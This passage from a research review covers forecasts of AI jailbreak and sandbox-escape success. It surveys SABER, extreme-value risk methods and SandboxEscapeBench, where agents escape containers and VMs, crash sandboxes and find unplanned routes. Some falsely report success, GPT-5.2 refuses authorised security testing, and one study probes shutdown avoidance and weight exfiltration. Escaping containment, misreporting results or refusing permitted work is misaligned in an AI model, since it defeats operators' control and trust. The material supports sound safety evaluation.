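Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same distribution to attacks and call their method SABER. Under a beta distribution, a request that has withstood j attempts gives way on the next one with probability α/(α + β + j). Multiplying the chances of failure over k attempts gives the average share of requests still unbroken:

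F(k) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

For large k, this is close to

F(k) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

A tester who has made n attempts at each request already knows F(n). Dividing F(k) by F(n) cancels the constant in front, which leaves

F(k) ≈ F(n) × (n/k)^α

SABER's main version uses this last formula, which needs only the unbroken share after n attempts and an estimate of α. It works better than using the fitted α and β alone because it starts from a measured point.

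To test SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, on two models and with two automatic graders. They then drew 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate at 1,000. Across the twelve combinations, SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple estimate. The simple estimate takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, so it treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable and one with a single success as almost certain to break within 1,000. Its prediction is therefore nearly the same as the share of requests already broken in the first 100 attempts.

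These results are for GPT-4.1-mini with one of the graders. ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1 are models trained to write attacks. The average p comes from the fitted distribution.

| Attack | Average p | α | Simple estimate for 1,000 | SABER forecast for 1,000 | Measured at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 27% | 0.16 | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Random variation | 15% | 0.37 | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
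| Jailbreak-R1 | 20% | 0.99 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

The second row's forecast can be approximated by hand. After 100 attempts, 77.2% of the requests have been broken and 22.8% have not. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share by (100/1,000)^0.37, or 0.427, which leaves 9.7% unbroken and gives a forecast of 90.3%. The paper's figure is slightly lower because its α comes from a separate fit to each small sample.

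The same formula answers the reverse question of how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate. For a target of 95%, the unbroken share must fall from 22.8% to 5%, a factor of 4.55. The required number of attempts is

100 × 4.55^(1/0.37) ≈ 6,000

This answer is much less certain than the forecast of 90.3%. Starting from the measured 92.6% at 1,000 attempts and using the same α, the formula gives about 2,900 attempts. An error of two points in the success rate doubled the estimated number of attempts, because the curve is nearly flat there. Calculating a retry cap from a tolerable breach rate has the same problem.

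Feng and colleagues report better results for this reverse question. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted that three attacks would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to reach 95%, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. But all of these numbers were less than two and a half times the number of attempts already made. They also say that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite. Cutting the unbroken share to a tenth takes almost two million times as many attempts when α = 0.16, but 17 times as many when α = 0.81.

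The table shows why a single-attempt success rate is a poor guide to success over many attempts. ADV-LLM has the highest average p but the lowest success rate at 1,000 attempts. Random variation starts out behind ADV-LLM and overtakes it at 15 attempts. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random variation has a fitted average p of only 5%, yet it broke 97.6% of the requests within 1,000 attempts. Almost no request was easy (β is 14.3), but few were nearly impossible. Hughes's formula, fitted to that curve at one attempt and at ten, would predict 87% at 1,000, while the beta distribution gives 97%. The formula misses this faster rise at higher attempt counts, which may be one reason Hughes's forecasts were too low where final success was high.

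SABER also tends to underestimate, whereas a safety tester would prefer overestimates. Nine of its twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% against a measured 88.6%.

### When tasks differ in ways the sample misses

A fitted α describes a set of tasks. It can't predict the curve for a single task, where the chance that every attempt fails still falls exponentially, and it may be wrong for a different set. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of tasks as well as the number of attempts. In simulations with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most accurate α from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. On real requests, SABER's average error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.9 points with 40. The container tests described earlier had only 18 tasks, so a similar fit there would be even less reliable.

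The beta distribution may also have the wrong shape. It fitted nine of the twelve combinations acceptably, but the other three had borderline results or too many requests with p near 0 or 1, which suggests two distinct groups of requests instead of one continuous spread. Sandboxes could easily fall into two groups as well, if some have a particular flaw and others don't.

The odds also depend on how an attacker spreads attempts over targets. With the fitted values for random variation on GPT-4.1-mini, 30 attempts at one randomly chosen request have about a 65% chance of at least one success. The chance rises to 99% if each attempt is at a newly chosen request, because the attacker no longer risks using all 30 on a hard one. A forecast for copies of an agent that all face the same sandbox would therefore be too low for copies spread over many different sandboxes.

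### The worst query in a large deployment

Deployed models mostly face the second situation, in which many different queries arrive once each. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst of tens of thousands of queries will be from a sample of 100 to 1,000. For each sampled query they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, so even a query that has never produced a bad answer can provide information.

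The largest values of p in a sample tend to grow with the size of the sample, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests how. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In terms of p, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

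For example, suppose that one query in 100 has p of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has p of at least 0.001. This tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log₁₀ p by 0.75, from 4 to 3. Applying the same factor to the next two tenfold increases gives 2.25 and 1.69. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have p of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%, although no query in the sample had p close to either value.

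Jones and colleagues use these quantiles to forecast three measures of risk. "Worst-query risk" is the largest p among the deployed queries. "Behavior frequency" is the share of queries whose p exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. "Aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one bad answer if each query is asked once, which equals 1 minus the product of (1 − p) across all queries. Aggregate risk can be high even when every p is small, just as a breach can be likely over many attempts that each have a small chance of success.

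The forecasts are rough. In the main tests, which concerned how likely Claude models were to produce a specific harmful text, the extreme-value method's worst-query forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The comparison method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated 72% of the time, against 34% for the extreme-value method. The gap was larger for behavior frequency, where the extreme-value method's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the comparison method's was more than three. For aggregate risk forecast from 1,000 queries, the average errors were 1.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude, respectively.

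One test was more relevant to containment, though answering its multiple-choice questions is very different from escaping a sandbox. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own weights elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. When no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the other method tested.

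The method would also be harder to use on agents. For a fixed text, a tester can calculate a very small p from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. For a run of several hundred commands, there is no such shortcut, so the tester would have to repeat the run many times or find some measure of partial progress.

### Polynomial growth, exponential growth and a ceiling

Every long forecast depends on values of p too small for the sample to reveal. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, show how the smallest values determine the shape of the curve. Under a mild assumption about the distribution near its lower end, the unbroken share for large k is approximately

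F(k) ≈ C k^(−ν) e^(−μk)

Here μ is −log(1 − p_min), where p_min is the lowest value that p can approach, and ν depends on how rare the requests near that minimum are. If some requests have p arbitrarily close to zero, then p_min and μ are zero and only the power law remains, which is the polynomial regime. If p stays above some positive minimum even for the hardest request, the exponential factor eventually dominates.

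In experiments by Halder and colleagues, attacks without specially crafted text followed the polynomial curve. Adding such text to the requests moved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, towards the exponential curve, while GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to polynomial. The researchers attribute the difference to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. A strong enough attack raises p for every request, including the hardest.

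The exponential factor has no noticeable effect until k gets near 1/μ, which makes forecasting difficult. The opposite case, in which some p are exactly zero, is just as hard to detect early on. The table extends the example above from 77% after 100 attempts, under three assumptions about the unbroken requests.

| Requests still unbroken after 100 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
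|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| p continues down to zero, with α = 0.37 | 77% | 90% | 96% |
| Same exponent, but p is never below 0.1% | 77% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The measured value at 1,000 attempts was 92.6%, between the values in the second and third rows. The first row is the simple estimate's unstated assumption, which was badly wrong here but would be right for a sandbox with no usable flaw.

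A beta distribution puts no probability on p = 0 exactly, so its forecasts always approach 100% in the end. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of the requests is unbreakable:

success rate = (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α))

The curve then levels off at 1 − π. Estimating π is difficult because 100 failures can't distinguish a request with p = 0 from one with p = one in a million. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a set in which half the problems had p = 30% and half had p = 0. With attempts divided equally, their forecast of pass@1,000 was too high because the fit assigned some impossible problems a small but nonzero p. Giving most of the attempts to the unsolved half quickly brought the forecast down towards the true 50%. This allocation works for forecasting pass@1,000, but the rule of three still applies to the problems that remain unsolved.

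### When the grader is wrong

All these methods predict how often a grader will report a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2-7B on 50 harmful requests, asking each one 100 times without any attack. A grader that looked only for phrases of refusal reported a success on all 50 requests. Another grader, which also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, reported a success on 25. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

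False positives, in which the grader reports a success that did not happen, distort the results more as attempts accumulate. In Halder and colleagues' terms, a grader that wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts gives every request a measured p of at least 1%. The measured curve then becomes exponential, which hides any ceiling.

False negatives, in which the grader misses a real success, do less harm if they occur at random. A grader that misses half of all successes halves every p, which has nearly the same effect as halving the number of attempts. With α = 0.37, this makes the measured unbroken share about 1.3 times too high but does not change the exponent. False negatives do much more harm if the grader always misses a particular kind of success, because p then appears to be zero wherever only that kind is possible.

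The two kinds of error can also interact. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once their grader reported a success, then checked the reported successes by hand. When they overturned one, they counted the request as a failure, though further attempts might have broken it. Some of their curves therefore flatten at large k, as they would if some requests were unbreakable.

SABER's average error of 1.66 points doesn't include grading errors, because the same grader marked both the sample and the result predicted from it. Changing the grader lowered the measured success rate of random variation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 1,000 attempts from 97.6% to 88.0%, a much larger difference than the forecasting error. In sandbox tests, using a secret string that the agent can obtain only by escaping nearly eliminates false positives, but it can't detect a breach in which the agent never reads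 the file holding the string.

### Whether later attempts resemble earlier ones

Every forecast here also relies on later attempts coming from the same distribution as the sampled ones. The experiments were designed to guarantee this. Feng's and Jones's groups each collected one large pool of data and used one random part to predict another. Kazdan's group did the same with attempts that Brown's and Hughes's groups had recorded, and Hughes's group resampled its own attempts. The reported errors therefore measure how well the statistical methods work when this assumption holds, but they don't measure how often it holds in practice.

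Predicting the success rate of many attempts from a few can fail simply because the attempts don't really differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate for N attempts means little unless either the attack or the model's response varies between them. If both are fixed, 1,000 attempts amount to one attempt repeated. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A high ratio rules out literal repetition, but a thousand differently worded refusals could still come from a model that never reconsiders the request.

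The distribution also changes with the method of attack. Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with the same requests and the same grader, and found α values of 0.16, 0.37 and 0.99. After a tenfold increase in attempts, 69% of the previously unbroken requests are still unbroken under the first attack, compared with 10% under the last. If a tester samples one kind of attack and the attacker uses another, the prediction can be off by far more than any of the published errors. A new tool or a longer token budget could have a similar effect for an agent in a sandbox.

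Success rates can drift even when the set-up seems constant. Qwen3.8-Max's rate on the software reconstruction tasks, for example, fell by nearly half after the first round. An attacker who learns from failures would instead succeed more often over time. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which later attempts use the results of earlier ones, and Jones and colleagues leave adaptive adversaries for future work. A tester can check for drift by keeping the attempts in their original order, fitting the curve to the early ones and comparing its forecast with the later ones. Shuffling the attempts first, as these studies did, would hide any drift.

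## Container escapes in the SandboxEscapeBench tests

SandboxEscapeBench, a set of container tests, provides far less data than the forecasting studies had, with only five attempts per model at each of its 18 tasks. Marchand and colleagues built the tests and released them in March 2026. Newer models overtook the benchmark within two months, so the researchers added results for those models when they revised the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

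According to the paper, no earlier benchmark had tested container escape systematically. The 2026 review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists SandboxEscapeBench among six papers on escape and adversarial tests. Some of the others cover different questions, such as whether an agent will run code known to be risky.

Each task has one planted weakness of a documented kind. Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight concern the runtime, which starts containers and sets their permissions, and six concern the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. Some weaknesses are misconfigurations, such as excessive privileges, and others are old flaws that an up-to-date system would have patched. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* adds that the institute keeps other tasks private for security and test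 integrity.

A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5, mainly by how long a specialist would need. Level 1 tasks take under ten minutes, and level 2 tasks take up to half an hour. Tasks at levels 3 to 5 take between about half an hour and two hours, so the order of these levels is less certain. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and the three ratings for each task were within two points of each other. One of the two additional experts rated both level-4 tasks as level 3.

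### Results by difficulty

The original nine models had 2.5 million tokens per run, and the newer ones had 100 million. The last column shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of its five runs.

| Model | Tokens per run | Level 1 (3 tasks) | Level 2 (3) | Level 3 (7) | Level 4 (2) | Level 5 (3) | All runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% | 18 of 18 |
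| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% | 10 of 18 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 8 of 18 |
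| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 6 of 18 |

The other five original models scored between 10% and 28% overall, with a single success above level 2 among them.

The stronger models had almost no trouble escaping through common misconfigurations. Mythos Preview did much better at level 5 than at level 4, which suggests that the experts' ratings are a poor guide to which tasks are hard for a model. No other model in the table solved either level-4 task or one particular level-3 kernel task in any run.

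Retries added little to GPT-5's success rate. It succeeded in 44 of its 45 runs on nine tasks and in none of its runs on the other nine, so its pass@1 was 49% and its pass@5 only 50%. Retries helped Mythos Preview more at level 4, where it succeeded in only 30% of its runs but solved both tasks.

The newer models had 40 times as many tokens, so the rise from Opus 4.5's 52% to Opus 4.6's 66% reflects a bigger budget as well as a newer model.

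The table above follows the paper's full results, which differ from the figures in its text for Claude Opus 4.5. The text reports no successes at level 5 and a 49% success rate overall, and a later passage gives 56%. The widths of the published intervals imply that the table's 52% is 44 successes in 84 counted runs. Dividing the same 44 successes by the planned 90 runs gives 49%. The 56% matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18), although the paper describes it as a share of runs. It can therefore be fairly compared with Mythos Preview's 100%, which is also a share of tasks.

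### What five runs can show

Marchand and colleagues give a 95% Wilson interval for each result. For n runs with an observed success rate r, the interval contains every p that satisfies

|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The right side is 1.96 standard errors, calculated as if p were the true rate. When no run succeeds, r is zero. Squaring both sides and dividing by p then gives

p ≤ 3.84 × (1 − p)/n

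and solving for p gives

p ≤ 3.84/(n + 3.84)

For n = 5, the bound is 43%, close to the 45% from the one-sided method used earlier. By the same reasoning, five successes in five runs are compatible with p as low as 57%.

One success in five attempts isn't much more informative than none, since the confidence interval for the success rate runs from 4% to 62%. At the lower end, an agent would need nearly 20 attempts to have an even chance of escaping, while at the upper end it would have a better than even chance with a single attempt.

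Averages for whole levels have narrower intervals because they pool more runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 35 of its runs at level 3, so the upper bound on its average p there is 10%, but the upper bound for any one of the seven tasks is still 43%.

Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks partly by luck. With n = k = 5, the pass@k estimator only measures whether a task was solved at least once, so one success in five runs counts as much as five. At level 4, the model succeeded once in five runs on one task and twice on the other. If 20% and 40% were the true probabilities, five new runs would have a 67% chance of solving the first task and a 92% chance of solving the second. If all 18 observed rates were the true probabilities, the model would have about a 60% chance of solving every task again in a repeat of the experiment. With 20 runs per task instead of five, that chance would be about 99%.

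### Success against the token budget

The success rate rose roughly log-linearly with the token budget, meaning that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Marchand and colleagues estimated the rate at each budget by counting how many of the full-length runs had already succeeded by that number of tokens, rather than running the models separately at each budget. The estimates for smaller budgets therefore depend on the assumption that an agent under a tighter cap would have begun in the same way.

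The average success rate can rise smoothly with the token budget even if each task goes from never solved to always solved at a single threshold. Suppose four tasks need 100,000, 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, and the agent always succeeds once it has enough. The average is then 25% at 100,000 tokens and rises by 25 percentage points with each doubling up to 800,000, which is perfectly log-linear. Marchand and colleagues likewise warn that the trend describes the set of weaknesses and that a single weakness need not follow it. An operator with one sandbox may therefore see no successes until the budget passes some unknown threshold.

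Going from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens is just over five doublings. The newer models roughly followed the log-linear pattern until they reached 100% success on the easier tasks, but the curves flattened before that on the harder ones.

Many of the original runs cost about $1 each, so a hundred of them would cost about $100. If each run had a 5% chance of breaching a barrier, the chance of at least one breach in a hundred runs would be more than 99%. Runs that use a large part of a 100-million-token budget would cost far more.

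In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness each container had. Below 100,000 tokens, this hint sped up both models considerably, which suggests that they had spent much of their early effort finding the weakness. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but made little difference for GPT-5. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learns useful things about the system when it searches for the weakness without a hint.

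The Opus 4.5 result shows how much an agent can gain from information passed between attempts. If an agent identifies the weakness during a failed attempt and leaves a note, the next attempt starts with something like the researchers' hint. The benchmark's five runs were independent, so its success rates don't include any such gain.

### Longer runs or more runs

Marchand and colleagues examined the token counts of the successful runs to see whether a fixed number of tokens is better divided into a few long attempts or many short ones.

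On some tasks, such as a level-3 task with an excessive privilege, successful runs fell within a narrow range of lengths. The agent apparently had to do a minimum amount of work, and a run that stopped earlier had almost no chance. Suppose an attempt needs one million tokens to have any chance, and then succeeds half the time. Four such attempts use four million tokens and have a 94% chance of at least one success. If the same tokens are split into eight attempts of 500,000, the chance is zero. On such tasks, a compute cap below the threshold is more effective than any retry cap, provided that the operator knows where the threshold is and later attempts can't build on earlier ones.

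On other tasks, successful runs varied widely in length, including on a level-2 task where the container was not properly separated from the host's processes. The researchers interpret this variation as a sign of a more random search, in which several short runs may do better than one long one.

A wide spread alone doesn't establish that, however. If every token has the same chance of bringing success no matter how long the run has lasted, the odds depend only on the total number of tokens, and splitting them into shorter runs makes no difference. Short runs do better only if an agent's chances decline as a run goes on, for example because it is stuck on a bad idea. The theory of restarts covers the general case.

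The evidence also covers only successful runs, so it doesn't show how often agents used up long budgets without escaping. Most models solved that level-2 task in all five full-length runs, so the choice between long and short runs matters there only when tokens are scarce.

Most successes in the original tests took fewer than 25 messages, but more than 10% of the successes by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 took over 100. A tight step cap would have prevented these longer successes but not most of the others.

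### Agents that broke their own sandbox

In the 100-million-token runs, agents sometimes crashed the sandbox while trying out an exploit and could then run no more commands. Marchand and colleagues had not seen this problem in the shorter runs. An automated search of the failed runs found 75 such cases. The whole virtual machine stopped responding in 18 of them, and the container or the software that managed it failed in the other 57.

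Crashes accounted for all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, seven at level 4, five at level 3 and two at level 5. They also accounted for 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31 failures, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32.

This changes what the flattened curves on hard tasks mean. Suppose each step of a run has a probability s of success and a probability c of a crash that ends all useful work. The chance that success comes first, at step i, is (1 − s − c)^(i−1) × s. Adding this up over all steps gives

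chance of eventual success = s/(s + c)

If each step has a 0.1% chance of finding the exploit (s) and a 0.2% chance of a crash (c), the agent's chance of escaping is 26% after 500 steps and 32% after 1,000, and it can never exceed one in three. Without crashes, the same agent would have a 63% chance after 1,000 steps, and that chance would keep rising.

Retrying in a fresh sandbox can get an agent past this ceiling, but extending a run can't. In the example, five full-length attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. Mythos Preview's results at level 4 fit this pattern. All seven of its failed runs there ended in a crash, so more tokens would not have helped them, but five attempts per task were enough to solve both tasks. An operator who looked only at the flat curve might wrongly conclude that the sandbox was containing the agent.

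For the other models, crashes explain only part of the plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 had 11 failures without a crash and GPT-5.5 had 17. Excluding the crashed runs raises Opus 4.6's success rate from 66% to 84% and GPT-5.5's from 64% to 77%. Those adjusted rates are probably too high, because crashes typically followed kernel or runtime exploits, which the harder tasks require.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and stop the agent. Whether a crash stops the agent depends on how the operator responds. If software automatically restarts the container and the agent's task, the agent loses one attempt but gets another. The operator could instead block further attempts until someone has investigated the crash. Judging by the level-4 results, where seven runs in ten crashed, that rule would keep Mythos Preview's chance of a breach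 at about 30% however many retries it was allowed.

The researchers attribute the crashes to a small risk at each step that adds up over very long runs. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, since the typical crash came just 11% of the way through the transcript. But agents could keep sending messages long after a crash. Some submitted guesses at the secret string, and some tried to tell the testers that the environment had broken. These messages lengthen the transcript and make the crash look earlier than it was. Stronger models are also more likely to reach the complex exploits that cause crashes, so the longer budget may not be the only reason that crashes appeared.

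### Giving up and finding other routes

A larger budget does not help an agent that gives up early. GPT-5.2 gave up in most of its failed runs, often after only 20 to 30 commands, saying the task was impossible or beyond its abilities. When an agent replied without issuing a command, the test program asked it to continue, and this happened hundreds of times in GPT-5.2's failed runs. GPT-OSS-120B stopped early in 80% of its failed runs and GPT-5-mini in 67%.

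GPT-5.2 scored 27%, compared with 49% for the older GPT-5, partly because of refusals. About 46% of GPT-5.2's runs contained a refusal, usually a demand for proof of authorisation, even though the standing instructions described the agent as a security tester with permission to do whatever was necessary. Marchand and colleagues say that refusals explain many of the failures among the GPT models that refused often, and suggest that a change in training may also have weakened GPT-5.2's skills.

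Other agents failed because they wrongly identified their attempts as successful. DeepSeek-R1 reported success in 87% of its failed runs and GPT-OSS-120B in 67%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 never falsely reported success.

During development, capable agents found four escape routes that the researchers had not planned. Two relied on default login details in the virtual machine, and two on a kernel flaw other than the planted one. The researchers closed each route and read the transcripts of successful escapes to look for more. Claude Opus 4.5 found one of the four on the level-5 task where the full results credit it with two successes. This might explain why the paper's text counts none there.

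These routes matter for estimating p because an agent needs only one working route to get through a barrier. If a planted flaw works in 10% of attempts and an unnoticed one independently works in 20%, the true p is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Security specialists built this benchmark and looked for gaps, but agents still found four that they had missed. An operator who calculates p from known weaknesses alone gets a lower bound.

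### No defenders, and harder barriers

The agents faced no monitoring, no logging and no time pressure apart from the token limit, and they didn't need to be stealthy. Every container had a weakness known to be exploitable, whereas a well-maintained one might have none. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against reading the success rates as the likelihood of a breach in a defended system. However, the agents had no search tool and no memory from one run to the next, and better-equipped agents might succeed more often.

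The researchers also told the agents to escape, so the results don't measure how often an agent would try on its own. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) set out to measure that in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*.

The benchmark quickly became dated. In March 2026, AISI reported that no model had solved the hardest tasks and that every successful escape had used a previously disclosed flaw. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Marchand and colleagues note that scores on Cybench, an older set of security challenges, rose from roughly 10% to 82% in about 18 months. By July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described the same problem across hacking benchmarks and reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were outpacing tests built around isolated, staged challenges.

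A stronger barrier may not prevent escapes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends at least a virtual machine with a container inside it, as in SandboxEscapeBench. But Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports an informal test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, instructed to escape, got out of a virtual machine on a developer's computer.

The tester, who worked for a security company, strengthened the system after each round. In the first round, the agent used a recently disclosed flaw and crashed the host before finishing, but the tester still counted this as an escape. It then escaped through flaws whose fixes had not yet reached the tester's version of the operating system. After the tester rebuilt key components from the latest source code, the agent escaped again using several flaws that nobody had reported before. That round went beyond SandboxEscapeBench,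 where every planted flaw was already public. The agent worked for about 12 hours, abandoned several approaches, and needed little from the tester beyond restarting the machine when it froze.

The agent did not escape from Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine designed for security, but it did crash the host. Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time, and recommends limiting how long agents can work and giving them a clean environment for each use. The test can't be used to estimate p on either system, because the tester changed the barrier between rounds and reported no repeated runs. The host was also easier to attack than a hardened server, since it ran an old version of its operating system with some protections switched off.

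Anthropic has moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. It also has unreleased models try to escape from its virtual machines so that it can find and fix the weaknesses first. Each fix lowers p for the next model, but only for escape routes found in testing.

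## One long run or many short ones

A budget of 100 steps allows one attempt of 100 steps or ten attempts of ten steps. Which option gives an agent the better chance of a breach depends on how early in a run breaches occur.

Suppose 20% of attempts succeed by step 10 and the rest never do, perhaps because the agent settles on a wrong idea early and sticks to it. A single 100-step attempt then succeeds 20% of the time. Ten independent 10-step attempts all fail with probability 0.8^10, or 11%, so the chance of at least one success is 89%.

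Now suppose that success takes 60 steps, and that half of the attempts that get that far succeed. One long attempt has a 50% chance. Ten short attempts have no chance, because each ends before step 60, and adding more wouldn't help as long as each starts from scratch.

A step cap of ten therefore prevents every breach in the second case. In the first case, it can make a breach more likely if the saved steps are used for new attempts. The cap alone can't raise the odds, because shortening a fixed number of independent attempts can only remove successes. But replacing one 100-step run with ten automatically restarted runs of ten steps each raises the chance of a breach from 20% to 89%. That chance keeps rising towards 100% if retries are unlimited, but stays at 20% if only one attempt is allowed.

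The token counts in the container tests hinted at both patterns. Experiments with larger budgets give a better idea of which one to expect.

### What longer runs add

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the cyber skills of AI models, published a joint study of very long runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each organisation tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the earlier history of a run so the model could keep track of it.

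The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, while the older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These tasks look like the 60-step case, but AISI says its samples were too small for precise success rates. Some may have a small chance of early success that a few attempts would miss.

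AISI's success rates rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million. The example doesn't show whether one long run is the best use of 50 million tokens, which would also allow 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past a particular barrier, the chance of at least one success is 72%, compared with 30% for the long run. But if the 5% is an average over tasks, and the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others at that length, the success rate after 25 attempts is still 5%.

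In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the same as in the original container tests, understates what current models can do. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models over time. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

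Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates that the leading models as a group have a horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million.

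The July work also supports the idea that a run needs a minimum length to succeed. Across cyber and software tasks, even the shortest successful run used more tokens when the task would take a skilled human longer. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and a one-hour task took millions. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Twenty attempts of 2.5 million tokens use as many tokens in total as one of 50 million, but on this evidence they would probably all fail. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on this network and a simulated industrial system from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

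Results in software engineering are less consistent. AISI cautions that gains at high budgets may not hold for all software tasks, citing results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, and raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench. However, these starting budgets were already large, and AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

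More attempts can help even when a longer single run doesn't. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr of METR reports that on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, scores from single attempts typically levelled off with time, but the best score kept improving as the number of independent attempts grew.

### Cost per success

One way to compare caps is by cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from its tests. On a cryptography task, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a task that involved moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. The second task has the higher success rate but costs over four times as much per success.

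These are averages, so an attacker may succeed earlier. On the cryptography task, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 41st attempt, after about $156 has been spent.

To see how the cap affects the cost, let F(t) be the share of attempts that succeed by step t. An attempt stops when it succeeds or reaches the cap. It takes step s + 1 only if it hasn't succeeded by step s, so with a cap of t its average length is

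A(t) = [1 − F(0)] + [1 − F(1)] + … + [1 − F(t − 1)]

It takes 1/F(t) attempts on average to get a success, so the average number of steps per success is

A(t) / F(t)

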